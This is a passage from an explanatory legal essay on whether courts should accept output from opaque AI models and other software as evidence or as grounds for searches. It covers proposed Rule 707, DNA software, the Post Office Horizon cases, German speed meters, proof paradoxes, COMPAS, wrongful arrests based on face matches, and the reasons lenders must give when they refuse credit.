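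Judges still have to work with the existing rules because Rule 707 is not in force. The committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Seikouri's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, but deepfakes raise the separate question of whether a recording is genuine. The meeting could not have brought Rule 707 into force, since the new draft still needed public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had calculated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving toward shelving the AI project.

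### How an opaque model would fare under the new draft

The May 2026 draft is the committee's most detailed attempt to decide what can replace an explanation. Under it, a party that offers AI output without an expert witness at trial would have to satisfy the same four requirements as in Rule 702. The party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence", but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof. The party would also have to give the other side fair notice.

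To explain how a system "reliably produced" an output, an expert might trace what led the program to pick the defendant's face, which nobody can do for an opaque model. She might instead describe how the developers trained the program and how rarely it errs, which a competent engineer can do for almost any model.

In its draft note on the rule, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules writes that if nobody can explain a process, a judge should "in most cases" find that the party offering its output has not shown the process to be reliable. But the party can "overcome the problem of inexplicability" if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and evidence such as validation studies establishes a low error rate.

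The committee asks judges to assess the evidence by considering whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. Suppose prosecutors offer a voice comparison model that was wrong once in 1,000 tests on clear studio recordings. If the recording in the case is a noisy call from a prison phone, those tests are weak evidence of the model's accuracy on that call, and the judge should probably exclude the output. Judges should also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access the system, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. *Weber* shows why reproducibility is relevant.

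The exception for output without any expert is less clear. The committee gives "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" as examples of proof that might suffice, but it does not say what makes circumstances exceptional. If strong validation studies are enough by themselves, companies with well-tested products will claim the exception. Some commenters thought that future AI might be able to validate itself, which would make an absolute requirement for an expert outdated. Others wanted an expert in every case. The draft is a compromise, and judges would have to decide which circumstances are exceptional.

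The draft note also misdescribes why models are opaque, attributing it to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself". Most opaque models do not program themselves while in use, because their developers have already fixed the parameters. A lawyer could therefore argue that the passage on inexplicable systems does not apply to a fixed model. The committee could prevent this argument by referring to systems whose results nobody can explain.

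Even if a judge admits the output after hearing from an expert, the party offering it does not have to call that expert at trial, so the jury might see a printout with nobody to question about it. The committee had been drafting language about this difference between machines and human experts since its November 2025 meeting. It suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable, and notes that the other side can bring its own studies, expert or contradictory outputs. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and defense lawyers in civil cases, asked the committee to consider whether that would be a meaningful test. The remedy also depends on the other side being able to pay for an expert, which many criminal defendants cannot do.

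The presumption against opaque models can leave juries to decide cases on worse evidence. Courts routinely let eyewitnesses identify strangers they saw briefly, without asking for an error rate, even though honest witnesses often pick the wrong person. A face-matching model with a much lower error rate under the same conditions might be better evidence. But a lawyer can ask an eyewitness how dark the street was. Jurors also have some experience of misremembering faces but none of a neural network's mistakes, so they may give the model's output too much weight.

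### Should a court treat an AI's statements as hearsay?

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposed in 2026 that courts treat AI statements as hearsay, which would exclude them unless an exception applied. Courts now usually admit such a statement if the party offering it can authenticate it and nobody successfully objects that it is really expert opinion.

The committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That reasoning is incomplete, because nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and the law responds by excluding much of what she said. Treating AI statements as hearsay would also cover some evidence that Rule 707 would miss. For example, if a chatbot summarized hours of traffic video and wrote that the blue car ran a red light, Rule 707 would not apply, because an ordinary witness could have testified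 to that without being an expert.

The hearsay exceptions are hard to apply to AI output because lawmakers designed them around people. For example, courts admit some statements against a speaker's own interest because people seldom invent things that harm them, a reason with no obvious counterpart in a language model. If the exception for routine business records applied unchanged, a company that ran an unreliable model every day might get its output admitted more easily than a company that ran a good model once. Rule 807 lets judges admit other hearsay if it has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply that rule to AI output, a judge would probably ask how the system performed in tests, much as she would under Rule 702. An expert can also sometimes base her opinion on hearsay that the jury may not see, so an AI's conclusion could still reach the jury through her.

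### DNA mixture software

In American courts, the complex software evidence that judges have the most experience with is the analysis of mixed DNA. A swab from a gun, for example, may contain DNA from several people. A laboratory instrument analyzes the sample and produces a chart of peaks, which indicate the genetic variants present at a number of locations and roughly how much of each there is. Different people's peaks overlap, and if someone left very little DNA, their peaks may be missing.

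Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix try a very large number of combinations of genetic profiles and give more weight to those that better account for the peaks. They then calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed DNA with their probability if an unknown person contributed it instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. The odds that he contributed may be higher or lower than 1,000 to one, because they also depend on the other evidence.

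These programs are not opaque in the way a neural network is, because people chose the equations and experts can read and dispute them. But few defense lawyers can, and the companies have resisted disclosing the source code.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police found a pistol in a house where a man with a felony conviction lived. The gun carried DNA from three people, and the STRmix software attributed about 7% of it to a profile consistent with his. It calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million, meaning that the DNA mixture was 49 million times as likely if he had contributed to it as if he had not. A trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors and reversed. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered the software, and many laboratories used it. In one study, researchers compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who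 had not contributed to them, and STRmix correctly ruled out 99.1%. Most of the wrong inclusions had low likelihood ratios.

The study is good evidence that STRmix seldom implicates the wrong person, but it cannot confirm a ratio as large as 49 million. Even if none of the 300,000 people had received such a high ratio, the rule of three would show only that false results of that size occur less than about once in 100,000 comparisons. Confidence in the larger figure has to come from the equations and genetic data behind it, which experts can examine in the case of STRmix. If a neural network produced the same ratio in a way nobody could explain, a court would have no comparable reason to believe it.

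Parties can also dispute how well the tests match the case. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised the White House, found adequate evidence for such software only with mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The share in *Gissantaner* was about 7%. The appeals court considered more recent studies and left remaining doubts to the jury. Its ruling shows that validation can satisfy Rule 702 even if critics disagree about how widely the results apply.

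### Access to the source code

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court required prosecutors to give the defense TrueAllele's source code, under an order protecting the developer's secrets, before the trial judge decided whether the program was reliable. The developer had argued that its validation studies made this unnecessary, and that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court reasoned that a defendant cannot effectively challenge a program's reliability if his expert has to take the developer's word for what it does.

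New York's highest court was less demanding in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), upholding a murder conviction based partly on TrueAllele although the defense had never seen the code. The majority thought the validation studies showed general acceptance, which is still the test in New York. It also rejected the argument that the code was a witness whom the defendant had a constitutional right to confront, noting that he had been able to cross-examine the program's creator, Mark Perlin. Judge Jenny Rivera agreed with the result but not the reasoning. She was troubled that people with an interest in the program had taken part in much of the research supporting it.

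Reviews of other DNA software support Rivera's caution. New York City's medical examiner once used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. After a federal judge ordered the laboratory to disclose the code in 2016, the defense expert Nathaniel Adams found that under certain conditions the program dropped data from some genetic locations without notifying the user. The laboratory stood by its results, but defendants could not have questioned a step they did not know about. In Australia, Queensland authorities confirmed in 2015 that a coding fault in STRmix had affected results in 60 criminal cases. The fault arose only in particular circumstances, and the program's validation had not kept it out of casework.

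Source code would reveal less about an opaque neural network, so a court that follows *Pickett* should also give the defense a working copy of the model to run, like the one Eisai won in Britain, and information about the model's test data.

### England's presumption that computers work

Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English prosecutors could rely on a computer's records only if they showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

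This presumption helped to convict people who ran local post offices. Around the same time, the Post Office had introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, prosecutors treated it as evidence of theft or false accounting. One of those convicted, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010 over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault and asked for records that could show it. Courts eventually convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

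A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The presumption was only one cause of the convictions, since the Post Office had also failed to disclose what it knew about the system's faults. That failure made the presumption harder to displace, because defendants needed evidence of a malfunction and the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, controlled most of it.

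Horizon was an ordinary accounting system, and engineers could explain its bugs once they looked for them. The presumption is inadequate in another way for an opaque model, because it allows a court to assume only that the computer ran its program correctly. A model can do this and still be wrong. Sybil, for example, counted two electrodes toward a patient's risk of cancer without malfunctioning. A defendant who shows that a model is often wrong about people like him has not necessarily shown that the computer was out of order, so the legal test addresses the wrong question.

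In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views by April on changing the presumption in criminal cases, but it did not commit to a replacement. It is difficult to decide which evidence a new rule should cover, because almost every prosecution now involves a computer record. The ministry suggested excluding text messages, digital photographs and breath test results. Requiring proof of reliability for every phone message would revive the problem that led Parliament to repeal the 1984 rule. It is more manageable to require proof for software that draws a conclusion about the defendant, as Roth's wording for Rule 707 would.

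### Speed meters in Germany

German courts convict drivers of speeding every day using devices whose software nobody in the courtroom can explain. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice held that a trial court does not have to examine how a device works if it belongs to a "standardized measurement procedure", one whose conditions of use and steps are defined so well that the same circumstances should produce the same result. The trial court normally needs to state only the procedure the police used and the margin of error it subtracted. For many devices this margin is 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h and 3% above that, so a court would treat a reading of 84 km/h as 81 km/h.

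The courts accept these readings because the national metrology institute tests each type of device, officials calibrate the individual devices, and trained police officers must follow the operating instructions. A driver who disputes a reading has to point to something specific that may have gone wrong, but the authorities may hold the records that would reveal it, as in the Horizon cases.

The Federal Constitutional Court addressed this problem in November 2020. A driver had asked for measurement data that were not in his case file, and the lower courts had refused because he had not identified a specific error. The Constitutional Court held that his right to a fair trial entitled him to look for errors. Drivers can therefore obtain information that the authorities hold if they ask in time and the information is relevant to the accusation. They can give the data to their own expert, who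 may be able to recalculate the speed without knowing the manufacturer's software.

Some speed cameras delete the raw data behind their readings. In 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland ruled that a conviction based on such a device was unfair because the driver could not check the reading. Courts in other states declined to follow it. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a driver who argued that the police may use only devices that store raw data. It held that he had not adequately shown why a right to see existing data should oblige the state to create more. In most of Germany, a certified reading can therefore support a conviction even when nobody can recalculate it.

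That approach requires something reliable to test against. Engineers can drive a car past a speed meter, measure the car's speed independently and repeat the test in rain or heavy traffic. They could test an opaque model that reads license plates in a similar way. But they could not use this method to certify a model that judges whether a witness is lying, because investigators often never learn the truth. A chatbot that gives three different answers to the same question, as Copilot did in *Weber*, would not even meet the German definition of a standardized procedure.

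## Can an accurate prediction alone prove a case or justify a search?

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid and the rest climbed over the fence. The organizers sue one spectator, John, for the price of a ticket, and the two totals are the only evidence. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. John is 50.1% likely to have climbed the fence, which just meets that standard, yet few people would hold him liable. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published this puzzle, one of several now known as proof paradoxes, in 1977.

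Even if an opaque model is nearly always right and a judge admits its output, that output may show only that people like the defendant are usually liable. Courts are reluctant to decide cases on such evidence. Police need less evidence to search a car than a court needs to hold someone liable, and the US Supreme Court has allowed a trained dog's reaction to justify a search, although nobody can say how the dog decides.

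### The blue bus and the 99% rodeo

In a related puzzle, a bus injures a pedestrian and drives away. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route, and there is no other evidence of whose bus it was. The puzzle resembles *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which reached the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1945. One night, an oncoming bus forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a regular line on that street, but chartered buses could use it too. The court upheld a verdict for the company. It accepted that the mathematical chances might somewhat favor the driver, but it required evidence that could make a jury actually believe the bus was Rapid Transit's.

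Ruling against John on the statistic alone would be troubling even if the probability were higher. If only ten of the 1,000 spectators had paid, John would be 99% likely to have climbed the fence. But the organizers would have the same evidence against the ten who paid, so if it were enough to win, they could sue all 1,000 and win every time. A court would let a jury rule against John on the word of a guard who recognized him, even if guards identify the right person only 80% of the time. It is hard to say why the guard's word should be enough when the much stronger statistic is not.

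### What bare statistics might lack

Ross's *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* surveys the many answers philosophers have proposed. To see how they apply to AI, suppose a benefits agency sues a claimant to recover payments, and its only evidence is a flag from an opaque fraud model. Full investigations have found that 99 of every 100 people the model flagged had committed fraud.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the guard saw John climbing the fence, his climbing caused her testimony. The totals have no such connection to what John did. Whether the fraud flag has one depends on what triggered it, which may have been bank deposits of wages from the claimant's undeclared job, or her age and street. The agency cannot tell which, and the model's record is compatible with both. Even a correct flag can lack the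 connection. Sybil gave the cancer patient a high score, but the patient's nodules made no net contribution to it.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the missing quality is sensitivity to the truth. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. (This differs from the sensitivity of a test, which is the share of true cases it detects.) If John had paid, the guard would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the totals would have been almost identical. They thought courts should value sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. If courts relied on the totals, John would face the same lawsuit whether he paid or not, so the law would give him no reason to pay.

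Opaque models can meet this test more easily, because the agency can rerun the model without the deposits and see whether the flag disappears. But the agency also has to know what the claimant's file would contain if she were honest. If the deposits were gifts from her sister, they would be in her file whether or not she was honest.

Martin Smith argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that only some errors need explaining. If the guard wrongly reports seeing John on the fence, something must have gone wrong, such as poor light, a lookalike or a lie. If John turns out to be one of the ten who paid, nothing has gone wrong, because ten people did pay. For Smith, evidence supports a verdict if it would be abnormal for the evidence to exist and the verdict to be false, where "abnormal" means needing an explanation rather than being infrequent.

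The fraud flag probably fails Smith's test. The software worked as its developers intended, and they expected one flag in 100 to be wrong. If the claimant proves to be honest, her case therefore looks more like John's bad luck than like the guard's mistake, even if an engineer insists that something in her file caused the false flag. But guards also make mistakes at a fairly predictable rate, and it is not obvious why theirs count as abnormal. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann offers a counterexample to Smith's account and concludes that it neither explains the reluctance to rely on bare statistics nor resolves the paradoxes.

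Ross lists other accounts, including the idea that statistics can justify a high degree of confidence but not outright belief. No account has won general agreement, but under all of them, an opaque model's success rate does not settle whether it meets the requirement.

### The case for counting only accuracy

Legal probabilists think a standard of proof is simply a level of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* identifies the proof paradoxes as a key challenge to this view. A probabilist can reply that unease about relying on statistics alone is mistaken and leads to more wrong verdicts. At the rodeo, where only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid, a court that holds every spectator liable makes ten mistakes, while a court that holds nobody liable makes 990. The court cannot avoid the choice by declining to rule, because a plaintiff without enough evidence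 loses.

The same argument applies to a court that trusts eyewitnesses but rejects a more accurate model. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) expresses doubt that other qualities of good evidence straightforwardly show that statistics can never be enough. Even if nobody can know from the totals that John climbed the fence, a court might still be permitted to act on them.

Probabilists can also explain away part of the unease. The legal scholar David Kaye suggested in 1979 that a plaintiff who offers only a percentage makes people wonder why he has no better evidence. If the organizers had a camera at the fence and did not produce the recording, the real probability that John climbed it may be well below 50%. This explains the unease when the plaintiff seems lazy or evasive, but not when everyone knows that no other evidence exists.

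A rule's effect on future behavior matters too, along with its accuracy in the cases before the court. If courts made Blue Bus pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus on its route, it would pay for the 25% that other companies caused, and those companies would have less reason to drive carefully. A court could reduce the problem by making each company pay in proportion to its share of the buses. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which involved a drug that many companies had sold and that had harmed the daughters of women who took it. The court allowed daughters who could not identify the manufacturer to recover damages from several companies according to their market shares. Criminal courts have no similar option, because they cannot partly convict John to reflect a 99% probability that he is guilty.

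Some critics consider these puzzles too remote from real trials, in which parties almost always have other evidence. Enoch (2021) replies to one of these critics, the evidence scholar Ronald Allen, in *How to Theorize about Statistical Evidence*. Accurate opaque models make the puzzles less remote, since an agency with a 99% accurate fraud flag would be tempted to save the cost of an investigation. Kaye's question is a good reason to require an agency that can investigate to do so before it goes to court.

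### Is a face match a statistic or a trace?

Some machine outputs do better than the rodeo totals on the tests of causal connection and sensitivity. Suppose a camera films a shoplifter and a face recognition program matches the picture to a man called David. The shoplifter's face produced the picture, and the picture produced the match, so the match starts from a trace of the event, as the guard's testimony does. If David had been somewhere else, the camera would have filmed another face, which would probably not have matched his.

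The strength of a match also depends on how police found David. If the program wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a false match would be very unlikely when police already suspected him. But if they searched a database of ten million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches even if the shoplifter is not in it. Some programs always return the most similar faces in the database, so every search produces a candidate.

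DNA evidence raises the same issue. Blood at a crime scene is a trace of whoever left it, but the strength of a match depends on a statistic, the rarity of the profile in the population. When police identify a suspect only by searching a DNA database, lawyers call it a cold hit. Smith's account implies that a cold hit alone does not support a conviction, because a coincidental match would need no special explanation. Many people will find that hard to accept when the chance of a coincidence is one in billions, and some will doubt the account because of it.

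Whether a model relies on traces or bare statistics is a separate question from whether it is opaque or interpretable. A short points table that adds up a claimant's age, street and marital status is easy to understand, but it gives no information about what she did. A neural network that compares fingerprints is opaque but works from traces. A model that is given everything in a claimant's file is harder to classify, because nobody can tell from the output whether it reflects her bank deposits or her street. A court needs at least that much explanation to know what kind of evidence it has.

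### What a drug dog's alert can justify

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to have probable cause before they search a car or arrest someone. Probable cause means a fair probability that the search will find evidence or that the person committed a crime, and courts do not require that probability to exceed 50%.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when a dog's alert meets this standard. In 2006 a police officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired license plate. Harris looked nervous and refused to allow a search. The officer walked a dog named Aldo around the truck, and Aldo signaled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door handle. The officer searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo could detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was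 out on bail, the same officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted again, but the officer found nothing of interest.

Florida's highest court had required prosecutors to produce a full set of records in every case, including a log of how often the drug dog had been wrong on patrol. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. According to its opinion, as quoted in *Harris v. State*, a later Florida ruling in the same case, a court can presume that an alert provides probable cause if a genuine organization has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently completed a training program that tested its skill. The defendant can dispute this by attacking the training standards, calling his own experts, or showing that the officer prompted the dog, according to the UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides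 Probable Cause*.

Aldo could not explain his alerts, and the Court did not require anyone else to. It relied on validation, and sensibly preferred controlled tests to patrol logs, because trainers know where they hid the drugs, whereas officers seldom find out about drugs that a dog missed. The Court was less careful about false alarms. It suggested that Aldo might have smelled traces left on the door handle. That may be true, but the same suggestion could be used to excuse almost any mistaken alert, and drivers with no drugs still have their cars searched.

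Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks whether police could search a car because a model that is 80% accurate predicts that it is carrying drugs. Berman notes that courts have consistently considered evidence of statistical likelihood too general to justify a search when people rather than machines produce it. If 80% is the share of all cars that the model classifies correctly, and few cars carry drugs, most of the cars it flags will have no drugs in them.

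Even if 80% of the flagged cars contained drugs, *Harris* would not clearly cover the model. A dog responds to a smell coming from the car at that moment, while a model that flags a car because of its age, route and owner's address is closer to the rodeo totals. *Harris* is a better precedent for an opaque model that analyzes X-rays of truck cargo, because inspectors could test the model by hiding packages in trucks and counting how many it finds.

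### Does suspicion need a plausible account of the facts?

In *Plausible Cause* (2017), the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that accuracy is not enough to justify a search, because probable cause "is not about numbers or statistics" but about making police account for their decisions. On this view, police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation.

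Suppose an officer asks for a warrant to search a house because a model's estimate of the chance of finding an illegal cannabis farm there is 90%. If he can point to a very high electricity bill and an order for 40 grow lamps, the judge can ask whether someone raising tomatoes would buy the same things. If she learns that the prediction rests on the owner's religion, she can refuse the warrant however accurate the model is. If she has only the number, she can't look for an innocent explanation of the evidence or reject an improper basis for the prediction. In the article's abstract, Brennan-Marquez adds that unexplained decisions undermine the role of judges, which depends less on intelligence than on prudence. So a more capable machine would not solve the problem.

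*Harris* is an awkward case for this argument because no officer can say why a dog barked or sat down. But an officer can explain simply that the dog smells drugs and signals when it does. The judge knows what kind of fact the dog responds to, even if nobody understands its brain, whereas she knows only how often the cannabis model is right.

Another objection is that police can easily give plausible explanations for poor guesses. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge examined 4.4 million street stops. Officers had often justified them by citing "furtive movements", and they found weapons in 1.5% of frisks. These stops required less suspicion than a full search, but they show that requiring reasons does not guarantee accuracy. If an opaque model led police to search far fewer innocent people, innocent people would have good reason to prefer it. Brennan-Marquez's requirement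 would protect them better if judges also asked how often searches based on the same explanation succeed.

*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a reply to Brennan-Marquez's article, agrees that probable cause involves something other than probability. It disputes the article's broader claims that machines cannot provide explanations and that legal authority can come only from people responding to other people's accounts. Even if some machines could explain their outputs, that would not help a judge whose only evidence is a number from a machine that cannot.

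### A secret risk score at sentencing

At sentencing, unlike at trial, the defendant's guilt is no longer in doubt, and part of the judge's task is to predict what he will do next. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a risk score may influence that prediction. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

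The company treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighted his answers. He argued that this secrecy and the use of group data to sentence him violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin justices rejected his challenge. They noted that he could check the answers behind his scores, and that many of those answers came from public records or from him. They also found that the judge had given independent reasons for the sentence, so the scores had not determined whether Loomis could safely stay in the community.

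The ruling set limits on future use. A judge may consider the scores when deciding, for example, whether a low-risk offender could go on probation instead of to prison, or what conditions to set for supervision. She may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the determining factor in whether he can be supervised safely in the community. She must give other reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also warn her that:

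- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often;
- the state must keep monitoring the tool and updating it as its population changes.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the decision but would also have required judges to put on record "a meaningful process of reasoning" that addresses the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses.

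Her addition would help, because the limits are hard to enforce. If a judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway, the scores were unnecessary. If the scores changed the sentence, the judge can still write down other reasons, and an appeal court is unlikely to discover the scores' influence. The warning to be careful is also vague, because it doesn't specify how much less weight judges should give a score that nobody has validated locally. A Wisconsin validation study would have given them more definite guidance, even if the formula had stayed secret.

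### Arrests that rest on face matches

American police have arrested more than a dozen people in recent years after face recognition programs wrongly matched them to suspects, according to *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, a June 2026 CBS News report on a new lawsuit. That figure includes only known cases, and the programs' failure rate can't be calculated from it without the total number of searches.

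The clearest ruling came from Kentucky on November 6, 2026. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective for allegedly relying solely on a face match, although department policy allowed such matches only as leads. The judge refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violate clearly established rights. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the detective did what Osorio alleges.

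Police can usually find some corroboration, but it may be worth less than it seems. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts a Detroit carjacking in which the victim had spent hours with a woman who was apparently an accomplice. Police ran an image of her from a gas station camera through a face recognition program, which returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. The victim then picked an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff from a lineup. A prosecutor and a magistrate authorized her arrest. When the detective on the case, LaShauntia Oliver, saw Woodruff in custody, she realized at once she had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not.

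Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but ruled for Oliver in August 2025 because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause (Michigan Public, 2025). Oliver had both a face match and the victim's identification, but the two were not independent. The program had searched for women who resembled the suspect, and a witness is likely to pick such a woman by mistake even if she is innocent. The lineup would have been much stronger evidence if police had found Woodruff another way. Under a 2024 settlement in another wrongful arrest case, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match followed directly by a lineup.

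A judge can also require corroboration of a face match only if the judge knows that police used one. In Cleveland, police investigating the murder of Blake Story obtained a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home. According to *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a summary of a brief supporting Tolbert by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and others, the detective told the judge only that police had "received an identification" from a regional intelligence center. The identification came from a face search that had returned photographs of several people, and the detective had been warned to treat it only as a lead.

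In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle threw out the resulting evidence. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause by itself. The comparison fits in that police must confirm both, but developers can measure a program's error rate, unlike an unknown caller's. That September, the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Tolbert* (2025) reversed the ruling and returned the case to him. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert*, the appeals judges objected that he had not determined whether the detective's statement was deliberately or recklessly false, or whether the rest of it justified the search. They did not hold that a face match is sufficient. Prosecutors later brought a second appeal, in which NACDL (2026) filed its brief in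 April.

*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes regulating face recognition through warrants and describes state laws that already require probable cause or limit its use to serious crimes. A warrant requirement would mainly control when police may run a search. *Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) instead proposes using the rules and procedures of evidence law to reduce mistaken arrests and counter both secrecy and the belief that machines do not make mistakes. For a case like Tolbert's, the most useful rule would require an officer who asks for a warrant to disclose the face search, the number of candidates it returned, and any evidence against the suspect that did not come from the search.

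## Do explanations produced by machines meet the requirement?

Software can quickly and cheaply produce an explanation for almost any output of an opaque model. The explanation is usually easy to read, but it may not accurately reflect how the model produced the output. How much that matters depends on what the law requires. American lending law is demanding because a lender that turns down an applicant must give its actual reasons.

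### What a lender must tell someone it turns down

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has entitled rejected applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that marked an applicant down for the age of her car has to tell her so, even if she cannot see what its age has to do with repaying a loan.

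The law therefore requires faithful reasons but not much detail. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone. A lender can comply without knowing why short residence lowers the score its model produces, as long as it knows that short residence was one of the factors that lowered the score most.

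The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules against many lenders, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said a lender cannot defend itself by saying its model is too complex to understand. It added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender using them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the government's sample form if that was not the real reason.

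The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost an official interpretation of the law, but the withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A rejected applicant can still argue in court that a lender gave her the wrong reasons.

Colorado will add its own duties on January 1, 2027, under a law that replaced its 2024 AI law on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*, 2026) describes the new law as narrower than the old one, which never took effect. Banks will have to disclose clearly that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also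 cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

A bank can show customers their data even if its model is opaque. Someone whose file contains another person's unpaid debt could spot it and have it removed. But an applicant who sees 400 correct entries won't learn from them which ones led the bank to deny her loan. She still needs the reasons that federal law requires the bank to give.

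### A readable score with two main reasons

Identifying the main reason for a decision can be difficult even when the scoring rule is fully known. Suppose a lender gives applicants 1 point for every $1,000 of income and 5 points for every year of credit history, and requires 90 points for a loan. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and four years of history gets 40 points for income and 20 for history. Her total is 60, so the lender refuses her.

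The lender has to compare her with other applicants to say which factor hurt her more. The commentary on Regulation B allows a comparison with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

| Comparison group | Average income and history | Points she lost on income | Points she lost on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $60,000, 6 years | 20 | 10 | Income |
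| Applicants who just passed | $50,000, 9 years | 10 | 25 | Credit history |

Both answers are true of the score and the lender may use either, but they would lead the applicant to do different things. She may look for a better-paid job if she reads "income", or keep an old account open and wait if she reads "length of credit history".

A lender that uses an interpretable model still has to choose a comparison, but it can at least disclose its choice and use the same comparison for every applicant. If it could switch comparisons from one applicant to the next, it could always report whichever reason seemed less likely to cause trouble.

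### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

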